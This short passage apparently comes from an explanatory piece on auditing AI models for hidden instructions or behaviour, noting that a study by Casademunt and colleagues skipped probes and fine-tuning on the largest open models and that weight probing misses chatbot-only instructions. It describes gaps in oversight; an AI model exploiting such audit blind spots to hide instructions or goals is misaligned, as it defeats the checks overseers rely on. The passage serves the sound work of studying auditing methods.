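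Auditors can face obstacles even when a model's weights are open. Casademunt and colleagues left probes and fine-tuning out of their tests on the largest open models because of the models' size. Probing downloaded weights also wouldn't reveal an instruction that exists only in the company's chatbot.
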